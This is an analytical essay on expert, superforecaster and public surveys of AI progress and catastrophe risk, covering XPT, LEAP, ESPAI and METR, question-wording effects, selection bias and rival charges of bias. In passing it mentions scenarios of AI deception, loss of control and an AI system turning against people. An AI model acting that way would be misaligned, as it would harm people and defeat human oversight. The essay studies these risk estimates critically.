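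This is a good record for a scenario that many readers thought absurd. But the group graded its own work, and the predictions it could grade mostly extended existing trends. The scenario's alarming events come later, and they depend on assumptions about automated research and machine deception that grading the 2025 predictions couldn't test.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Todd found that AI company leaders were the main group that overestimated progress, though he thinks they were only slightly wrong. He estimates that things they expected within six months happened within six to 18 months. A wait up to three times as long as forecast is a small error only for short forecasts. At the same ratio, an event forecast within five years could take 15. Some of the leaders' claims were also more than slightly early. For example, Elon Musk wrote in December 2024 that AI was increasingly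 likely to exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

Company leaders have a motive for optimism because it attracts investors, but people with less to gain made a larger error in a randomised trial by METR. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose for each task whether they could use AI tools. Economists had predicted that AI would cut the time needed by 39%, machine learning experts had predicted 38%, and the programmers themselves had predicted 24%. The programmers actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

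The trial was small, and the true slowdown could have been anywhere from about 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so doing hundreds of tasks taught them nothing about how it affected their speed. Similarly, Larrick and Feiler's managers never saw how the people they rejected would have performed.

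METR reported on a follow-up with newer tools in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR didn't trust these estimates, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably made AI look less useful than it was. The experts of 2025 may have been right about where the tools were heading but overestimated how useful they already were to skilled people working on familiar code.

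An expert who follows benchmark scores may underestimate next year's scores and still overestimate how much today's systems help people at work. Epoch AI points out that tests such as RE-Bench use tidy tasks with quick feedback, unlike real research on millions of lines of code. Todd notes that most forecasters, including himself, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now.

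### From AI's abilities to its risks

Biology is the field where forecasts of AI's abilities are most closely tied to forecasts of its risks. In 2025 the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk that language models would help someone cause an epidemic. Most thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting until after 2030. The institute checked with SecureBio, which created the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 model had probably matched such a team by April 2025.

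Readers of the AI Digest made a similar mistake. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. The institute's study showed that experts underestimated how well AI would answer written questions. Epoch AI goes too far in saying the study found that experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people create biological threats, because someone who gets good advice may still fail in the laboratory.

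Unlike most forecasts of AI risk, those in the biology study included an estimate of how much the risk would rise if AI passed the test. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached that level. Anyone who held those views and accepts the test result should now put the chance at 1.5%. That would make their estimates consistent, but nobody has scored the 1.5% forecast.

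Most of the disagreement about AI risk may lie in that kind of conditional estimate. If a catastrophe requires some advanced ability, its probability is

P(ability) × P(catastrophe, given the ability)

Suppose two people both see a 40% chance that AI will gain a particular ability by 2030, and both raise it to 80% after seeing recent benchmark results. One thinks the ability would lead to catastrophe 20% of the time, and the other thinks 0.1% of the time. The first person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe from that ability rises from 8% to 16% and the second's from 0.04% to 0.08%, so they are still 200 times apart. Better forecasts of benchmark scores could bring people to agree on how likely AI is to gain the ability without bringing them any closer on how likely the ability is to lead to catastrophe.

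The XPT's results fit this account. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than the experts and had also given lower probabilities of an AI catastrophe, but given these correlations, their underestimates of progress are weak evidence that those probabilities were too low.

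This test could have missed a modest link. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. Thirty-eight questions, many of which share causes, also measure a person's skill imprecisely, which pulls any correlation toward zero. The accuracy score also covers subjects such as hydrogen prices, which may have nothing to do with judging AI. It would be more relevant to compare AI risk estimates with accuracy on the AI questions alone, but there are even fewer of those.

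Other XPT questions resolve in 2030 and cover spending on computer research, the share of people in the workforce, the share of American output that comes from software and information services, and the number of major public health emergencies. These outcomes reflect AI's effects on society more directly than a maths score does, so they should reveal more about whether people who foresee AI's abilities also foresee its consequences.

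One of the 2030 questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of machine superintelligence, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters' forecast by only about 1.09 to 1 (0.99 to 0.91).

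## What surveys say about AI risk, and how wording changes the answers

Until questions like these resolve, people's estimates are the only figures available for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Surveys have collected thousands of them since 2016. The answers depend on who responds, how bad the event has to be and the period the question covers. They also depend on wording that shouldn't matter. In one case, the format of the question changed the public's median answer by a factor of 750,000.

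### Estimates of catastrophe

In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who helped run the XPT in 2022, says it defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the median was 12% among AI experts and 2.13% among superforecasters.

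Dividing each group's median chance of extinction by its median chance of catastrophe suggests that experts expected about a quarter of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and superforecasters a little under a fifth. This calculation is rough, because the two medians may come from different people. But it suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about how bad one would be.

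LEAP used the same threshold for a catastrophe in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The table compares the XPT's medians with LEAP's. The LEAP medians come from Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
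| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' median for 2100 is much lower in 2026, but this doesn't show that experts became less worried, because the two groups of experts differ. The XPT's experts had signed up for months of debate about threats to humanity, while LEAP's include many economists and policy specialists who might never have joined such a tournament.

The superforecasters are easier to compare, because both panels drew on people with the same kind of forecasting record. Their median for 2100 hardly changed, while their median for 2030 rose tenfold even though only about half as much time was left. But both 2030 medians are tiny, and the rise may partly reflect a difference in procedure, since the XPT's superforecasters had debated the question at length before giving their final answers.

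A better way to measure a change of mind is to ask the same people the same question twice. LEAP did this with the Technological Richter Scale, on which the statistician Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the average level that experts expected AI to reach by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. Because the scale measures importance and not harm, these results show that experts and superforecasters expect AI to matter more, but don't show that they think it has become more dangerous.

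Estimates of catastrophe depend heavily on how fast people think AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that LEAP also asked for the chance of catastrophe in two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI in 2030 can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute calls this a fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the 2030 figure rises more than twelvefold.

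Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress would leave governments less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The possible causes they described included engineered diseases, autonomous weapons, a nuclear conflict escalated by AI, and an AI system that turned against people.

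Those routes make the phrase "caused by AI" hard to apply. If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a virus, forecasters may disagree about whether to count the deaths as an AI catastrophe, so two experts who expect the same events could give very different numbers for AI risk. When LEAP asked about catastrophes from any cause, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid future and about 30% in the slow one. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it would become involved in almost every catastrophe.

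Individuals can differ far more than group medians do. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 experts and forecasters, chosen because they disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Because of how the institute chose the participants, neither figure represents the views of a profession.

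### Estimates of smaller disasters

LEAP's ninth survey also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. An airliner crash caused by a fault in an AI system could be enough, so a high estimate isn't a prediction of catastrophe. Forecasters most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

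Superforecasters were more likely than experts to expect one of these smaller events, but less likely to expect a catastrophe. For 2050, the experts' median estimate for the smaller event was about 31 times their median for a catastrophe, while the superforecasters' was about 80 times theirs. Which group is more worried about AI therefore depends on the size of the disaster.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which people answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. This result seems less alarming when its threshold is compared with LEAP's. Examples of a catastrophic outcome included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial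 losses, and that dollar amount is the same as in LEAP's smaller event.

The chance that at least one of those 18 risks happens depends on how much they overlap. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. If a single disaster would count under all 18 headings, it could be as low as 10%. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event would happen by 2031 if it happened by 2050 at all. Combined with their 62%, that implies about 16% by 2031. The two panels' estimates could therefore be close together or far apart, depending on the overlap.

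A question's exact wording can also decide whether an event counts. LEAP asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds, and the median expert gave a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. The order didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, though many people would call it a restriction on AI.

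### What published AI researchers say

LEAP's panels are small compared with ESPAI's sample. AI Impacts ran the latest ESPAI in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, says that AI Impacts analysed answers from 1,580 researchers.

In the survey's best-known question, researchers estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18.3%. The 10% can't be compared with the XPT experts' 3% for extinction by 2100, because the general version of the question has no deadline and also covers outcomes in which humanity survives but loses control of its future.

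Researchers' answers changed less than the doubling of the median suggests. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an average answer of 16.2% in 2023, so the average rose by only about two percentage points. People usually answer such questions with round numbers such as 5% or 10%. If 49% of them say 10% or more and the next-highest answers are 5%, the median is 5%. If two more people in every hundred move up to 10%, the median becomes 10%. In the 2024 survey, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached 10%.

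*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports an earlier survey, run in 2019, that asked 296 machine learning researchers to divide their probability among five long-run effects of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median for "extremely bad" was 2%. This question differed from those behind the 5% and 10% figures, so the three numbers don't establish a steady rise. The five medians in the 2019 survey add up to 75%, although each person's answers should have added up to 100%. Medians, unlike averages, needn't add up to the total, which is a reason not to treat the 2% as one typical researcher's view.

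In ESPAI itself, the answers changed with the wording. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave different versions of the question to different researchers in 2023. When the question was about AI advances in general, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%. When it was about humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10% and the average was 19.4%. Giving the second a higher probability resembles the conjunction fallacy, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment and so can't be more likely than all of them together. A third version limited the question to the next hundred years, and its median was 5%, the same as with no time limit.

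The answers also change when the question doesn't mention extinction. Portfolio describes a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers. When asked an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Those who didn't name it may still think extinction has a 10% chance, because a person can take an unlikely disaster seriously and worry more about something already happening. In ESPAI, 83% of respondents said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

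Worried researchers also differ on what response they want. When asked which pace of AI development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the present one, 29% chose the present pace and 34% chose a slower one.

### When machines will do everything

AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do everything people do, and the answers depend on whether the question is about tasks or occupations. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some researchers estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the years by which researchers as a group gave each a 50% chance.

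| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people more than half a century before they could do every occupation. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so it is hard to see which occupation would be beyond machines that could do every task. The second date should therefore be no later than the first.

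According to Portfolio, AI Impacts isn't sure why the gap is so large. The phrase "every task" may make people think of tests and office work, while "every occupation" may make them think of nurses, priests and plumbers. Some researchers may also think a job involves trust or responsibility that no list of tasks captures. The gap has nearly halved since 2022, so researchers may be becoming more consistent, but 56 years is still a very large gap for people answering about their own field.

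The form of the answer matters too. AI Impacts asks some researchers for the year in which the chance will reach a given level, such as 50%, and others for the chance within a given number of years. Both kinds of answer describe the same probability curve, but the probabilities tend to imply later dates than the years researchers give directly. The people who estimated the distance from New Delhi to Peking were inconsistent in a similar way. Grace and colleagues combined both kinds of answer to get their published dates, so 2047 isn't the typical respondent's own answer.

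Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive depend just as much on how it is defined. LEAP defines it as a commercially available system that beats the top tenth of professionals at most of their tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. In spring 2026, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

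But people gave those years on the assumption that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The experts' overall estimate reaches 50% when their estimate on that assumption reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. Their estimate on that assumption is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so a straight line between the two reaches 62.5% in about 2057 or 2058.

Other researchers say AGI is already here. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Just over 22% said such a system already existed, and another 24% expected one within two years. The poll was small, so it shouldn't carry much weight. Still, someone could think that AI meets Cybernews's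 definition today but won't meet LEAP's until 2050.

### Percentages, odds and words

The largest effect of question format appeared when the XPT's organisers surveyed the public (Bouchard, 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*). The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% among people who answered with a percentage, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

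Neither number is likely to reflect a considered belief, since few of the people surveyed can have meant to choose between the futures the two numbers imply. If a 5% risk over 78 years continued at the same rate, humanity could expect to last about 1,500 more years. With a risk of 1 in 15 million over the same period, it could expect to last more than a billion years.

The two versions differed in more than one way, so we can't tell exactly which difference changed people's estimates. The examples may have acted as anchors and pulled estimates down toward the odds of freak accidents. A percentage scale may push estimates up, because anything below 1% needs a decimal point and 5% already feels small. LEAP co-author Connacher Murphy replied to Bouchard that this was a problem of measuring very low probabilities, which he distinguished from the effects of question wording. That seems right,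 but AI risk estimates are often low probabilities, so the problem applies to them.

AI researchers may be vulnerable to the same effect, since they answer ESPAI in percentages. To test this, a random half of them could answer in the "1 in X" format instead. If their median stayed near 10%, we could be more confident that it reflects their beliefs. The XPT superforecasters at least used decimals, as their 0.38% estimate shows.

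Opinion polls offer answers in words rather than numbers. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults in October 2025, in which 53% said it was somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. In September 2026, the polling company Public First surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. According to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report on the poll, between 55% and 65% of respondents in each country described the destruction of humanity by AI as almost inevitable, a substantial risk or a moderate risk.

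These results are hard to reconcile with LEAP's. The public in LEAP gave only a 35% chance of AI causing even as much harm as killing 50 people by 2050, a threshold that destroying humanity would certainly meet. YouGov's question, as SmarterArticles describes it, had no deadline, and some people may expect AI to destroy humanity after 2050. But others probably use "somewhat likely" for something they would put at 10% or 20% if asked for a number. In the Politico poll, "moderate risk" could mean almost anything. Only about 12% of people across the six countries chose the clearest answer, that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

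### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

A wording problem can also mislead the people who run a survey. LEAP's first survey, in 2025, described three possible versions of the world in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and finishes years of research in days or weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

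LEAP asked what percentage of its panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI progress, not how likely each scenario was. Bouchard compared this to an election, in which a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote might have an 80% or 90% chance of winning.

Suppose someone thinks that progress will be rapid with probability *p*. She expects a share *a* of the panel to choose "rapid" if it is, and a share *b* to choose it even if it isn't. The average share she should expect is

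*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 10% chance. She expects 90% of people to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't, so her answer is 22.5%. Another forecaster gives rapid progress a 25% chance, also expects 90% to choose "rapid" if it happens, and expects nobody to choose it by mistake. His answer is also 22.5%. The published 23% is therefore compatible with very different beliefs about AI.

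Even this calculation assumes that people knew how LEAP would score them. LEAP used squared errors, which reward people for giving the average they expect. If it had used absolute errors, the first person should have answered 15%, because she thinks 15% is by far the most likely result. Probably few people worked this out during a long survey. At least one superforecaster later said he had answered as if the question asked for a probability.

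In December 2025 the institute corrected its report and announcement to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute had a sensible reason for asking indirectly. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count how the panel voted, so LEAP can reward accurate answers. The institute could have kept this advantage and also asked people directly how likely each scenario was.

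Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario involves a lot of progress, so the three options may have anchored people to high expectations. Murphy replied that people could choose "slow" as the best match for any slower world, and that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Bouchard went too far in calling that scenario nearly AGI, since its description also says that AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways. But Murphy's replies don't rule out anchoring. Measuring it would require giving some panelists a version that starts lower, and Murphy said that LEAP was testing framing.

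The mistake affected one of 18 questions. It doesn't affect the estimates of catastrophe under slow and rapid progress, because in those questions LEAP asked experts for the probability of the catastrophe itself.

### Who answers, and what they know

Survey results also depend on who responds, which better wording can't fix. For the 2024 ESPAI, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is.

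Of the researchers who answered the questions about extinction or disempowerment, 51% gave at least a 10% chance. Because the response rate was so low, the true share could in principle be anywhere from about 5%, if none of the people who ignored the invitation would have said the same, to about 95%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is plausible. If researchers who give at least 10% were twice as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 34%, so about a third of the field would hold this view even with a strong selection effect.

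AI Impacts checked its 2023 survey for participation bias by comparing response rates across groups of researchers, and found that most groups replied at similar rates. This makes some kinds of bias less likely. But AI Impacts could compare only characteristics it could find out about people who didn't reply, which didn't include their opinions on extinction. Researchers of the same age in the same country may still differ in how much they want to be heard on the subject.

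According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks the survey's invitation list underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less of their research at the venues the list draws on. These people have the best view of the newest systems, and they also have money at stake.

The XPT had a different problem, which was that about half of its experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who remained were those willing to spend dozens of hours on questions about the end of the world.

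Self-selection can greatly skew survey results. Most people who attend an event on a danger, for example, probably take it seriously already. A Harvard audience answered a version of ESPAI's extinction question before a public event on AI and existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average of 50.5% and a median in the range from 40% to 60%, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Some of the gap may come from other differences, since the audience chose from ranges, answered more than two years later and saw an extra remark about AI development being unimpeded.

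Individual warnings in the news involve even more selection. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, then released interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that one interviewee put the chance of extinction at about 50% and another at at least 10%. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and says they aren't representative. The reasons behind their estimates are worth hearing, but the estimates can't be used to infer what AI company employees in general believe.

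In 2026, critics of these surveys again raised a more basic objection, that respondents may not know anything that lets them estimate the probability of extinction. Even a perfect sample would not fix this. Someone who designs image recognition software may never have thought about the question before the survey, but her answer counts as much as that of someone who has studied the subject for years.

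The framing effects support this objection. People with a firm estimate should give much the same answer however the question is worded, just as they would if asked their height in inches instead of centimetres. Researchers whose forecasts shift by half a century when the question says "occupations" instead of "tasks" are probably working out an answer on the spot. Their answers still have some value, because a researcher's quick reaction may draw on real knowledge of how fast systems are improving. But the difference between a median of 5% and one of 10% deserves very little attention.

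Medians also hide how much experts disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

### How the public came to expect slower progress than experts

In older surveys, laypeople expected human-level AI sooner than experts did. Toby Walsh found this in 2018, and so did Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2019. The median American in Zhang and Dafoe's survey gave a 54% chance that machines would be better than people at almost all economically relevant tasks by 2028. AI researchers in the 2016 ESPAI gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061.

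By contrast, Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of LEAP's forecasts. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%.

Changes in expert forecasts and survey questions may explain what looks like growing public scepticism. Between the 2016 and 2024 surveys, the experts' date for machines doing every task came forward from 2061 to 2042. Zhang and Dafoe asked the public about one sweeping event, which people may have pictured from films. LEAP's questions cover narrow measures and often supply the current value, which can hold estimates close to the present. LEAP could test the effect of wording by putting Zhang and Dafoe's original question to its public panel.

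Although the public expects slower progress, it is less optimistic than experts about AI's effects. In spring 2026, 57.5% of LEAP's experts and 69.8% of its superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of its public panel. When the Pew Research Center asked a similar question in 2025, 56% of experts but only 17% of American adults expected a positive effect.

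That 25-point difference between two samples of the public is larger than the difference between LEAP's experts and its public panel. Pew may have offered more neutral answer choices. LEAP's unusually persistent public panel may also like AI more than the average American does. If so, a random sample of the public might well put the chance of a deadly or very costly AI event by 2050 above 35%.

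## Arguments over whose judgment of AI risk is biased

People on both sides of the debate over AI risk often accuse the respondents to these surveys of bias when they dislike the results. Worried people think sceptics can't take seriously anything that has never happened, while sceptics think worried people have talked one another into a frightening story. Researchers have tested a few of these charges on AI experts and forecasters, but much of the evidence people cite comes from experiments on students and other laypeople.

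### Yudkowsky's list and his warning

In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (2006), Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the research on biases to disasters that could kill most or all of humanity. The essay is a draft of his chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He later became one of the best-known people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone.

Several of the ten problems Yudkowsky discussed would make people too calm. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, so he suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never gone extinct. He also described an experiment on scope neglect, in which people said they would pay an average of $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. In another experiment, 75%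 of people who were alone in a room filling with smoke reported it, but only 10% did when two other people in the room ignored it. Yudkowsky thought people might similarly take everyone else's calm as a sign that there was no emergency.

Other biases could make people too worried. At a forecasting congress, one group of professional analysts estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance that this would happen and the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, although adding an event could only make the outcome less likely. A detailed story about an AI takeover could mislead people in the same way, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a detailed story about how regulators will prevent one could too.

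Yudkowsky's evidence came mostly from students and other laypeople, with a few studies of professionals. In one, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it failed. Each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer, but none of the ranges did. None of the experiments was about AI experts, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that there was not yet an experimental literature on how people think about existential risks. The only AI forecaster whose errors he described was himself. He had once put a 90% chance on AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, and he now called that "complete gibberish".

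He warned readers that learning about biases could make them worse at reasoning. In experiments by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, students who knew more about politics were more prone to attack arguments they disagreed with and accept those they liked, because they had more material for counterarguments. Someone who learns about overconfidence can misuse that knowledge in the same way, by noticing overconfidence only in opponents. The bias blind spot makes this mistake easy.

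Yudkowsky advised looking for factual errors first. He argued that if a claim contains none, the psychology of the person making it hardly matters. He also thought some accusations of bias were more useful than others. For example, a critic who accuses someone of the conjunction fallacy has to list the details that make the story less likely, and both sides can then argue about those details.

### Charges against people who play the risk down

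The charge that sceptics rely too much on precedent has some direct support. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found that the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate between 11 sceptics and 11 worried people were somewhat anchored on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. But this assumption is often a good one. In the XPT, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The assumption would fail badly if AI caused something unprecedented, so whether relying on it is a bias here depends on the question the two groups disagree about.

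Scope neglect is a weaker charge. The experiments on birds measured how much people would pay to prevent a harm, not how likely they thought it was, so a low estimate of AI risk isn't evidence of scope neglect. Several sceptics in the debate also took small probabilities seriously. One called a 1% risk high. Another wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity would die as to a 25% chance. He may have been ignoring the 25-fold difference, or he may have thought either risk justified doing everything possible.

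Researchers have better evidence that people underestimate how fast AI improves, since most forecasters, including AI experts, expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. But a forecaster who understands exponential growth can still greatly underestimate progress by assuming the wrong doubling time. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold in two years, while one that doubles every four months grows 64-fold.

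The accusation that people play down the risk to protect their income relies on their motives. AI company employees may own shares and want to keep their jobs, but this doesn't show that money has changed their estimates. Some employees, such as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, have given high estimates anyway. Safety researchers have a financial interest too, since many depend on donors who think the risk is large. A fairer test would be to ask the same people for their estimates before and after they left an AI company or sold their shares, and compare any change with that of colleagues who stayed.

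### Charges against people who stress the risk

Sceptics often say that people who worry about AI choose to study AI risk, so a survey of specialists will find a lot of worry whether or not it is justified. Suppose 1,000 students read an argument that AI could cause extinction, and 5% find it convincing. If half of the convinced students and 1% of the others go into the field, about 72% of those entrants will believe the argument, mostly because convinced students were more likely to join.

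The XPT's experts were clearly a selected group. In the tournament's report, as quoted in a reader's comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters said they had attended an effective altruism meetup. These figures support the charge of self-selection, but people often read too much into them. The 42% covers all 80 experts, of whom only 32 were AI experts. Attending one meetup is also weak evidence of belonging to a movement, and people may have gone because they were already worried about AI. Comparing the risk estimates of attendees and non-attendees within each profession would be more informative.

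People make a similar complaint about the AI Impacts surveys. One commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* was concerned about a response rate of about 17%. But self-selection can also make a survey understate worry. A researcher who thinks advanced AI is too dangerous to build may leave the field and so won't appear on a list of people who publish AI research.

Critics also say that vivid scenarios have taken the place of evidence. One sceptic in the debate wrote that the worried group spent its time "gaming out doom-loop scenarios". *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* argues more broadly that many claims about AI risk rest on narratives and improvised models without evidence. A clarification from January 2026 defines "evidence" there as the kind policymakers use to choose between interventions. A sound theoretical argument wouldn't meet that standard, so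 the criticism is partly about what policymakers should require.

The 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI may be the best test of whether specific scenarios inflate AI researchers' estimates. The median estimate was higher when the question named loss of control as the cause. However, the question named a cause without telling a story, so the result doesn't show how much a long, vivid scenario would affect people.

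Another charge is that worried people conform to their community. In the debate, both the worried group and the sceptics thought that if their peers changed their views, that would be a strong reason to change their own. This could be social pressure, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people would take the change as a sign of important new information. Since both groups thought this way, the finding doesn't support a charge against the worried group alone.

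Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that XPT participants who argued strongly that AI was dangerous made unusually extreme long-range forecasts but not unusually extreme short-range ones. They also overestimated how worried other participants were. Karger and colleagues say this is consistent with people looking for evidence that confirms their views when the results are unlikely to embarrass them.

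This is some of the most direct evidence of bias on either side, but it has other possible explanations. An unbiased person who expected AI to become dangerous in 2060 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100. Overestimating how many people share your views is an error, but it doesn't show that the views are wrong.

The institute also reported that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe. The mix of participants could explain at least part of this result, which would weaken it as evidence against the worried group. If everyone assumes that others roughly agree with them, the people with the most common views will predict best, and superforecasters, who tended to give low estimates, made up more than half of the XPT's participants.

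The institute also found that people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from a general tendency to see the world as more or less dangerous. This tendency could be a bias in the worried people, the calm people or both.

The last charge concerns people's sense of their own importance. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the debate argued that if AI safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by admitting a mistake. This is speculation about motives, as is the charge that AI company employees are protecting their income. Sceptics also have some pride at stake, since changing their minds would mean admitting they had misjudged a threat to everyone.

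### Eight weeks of debate

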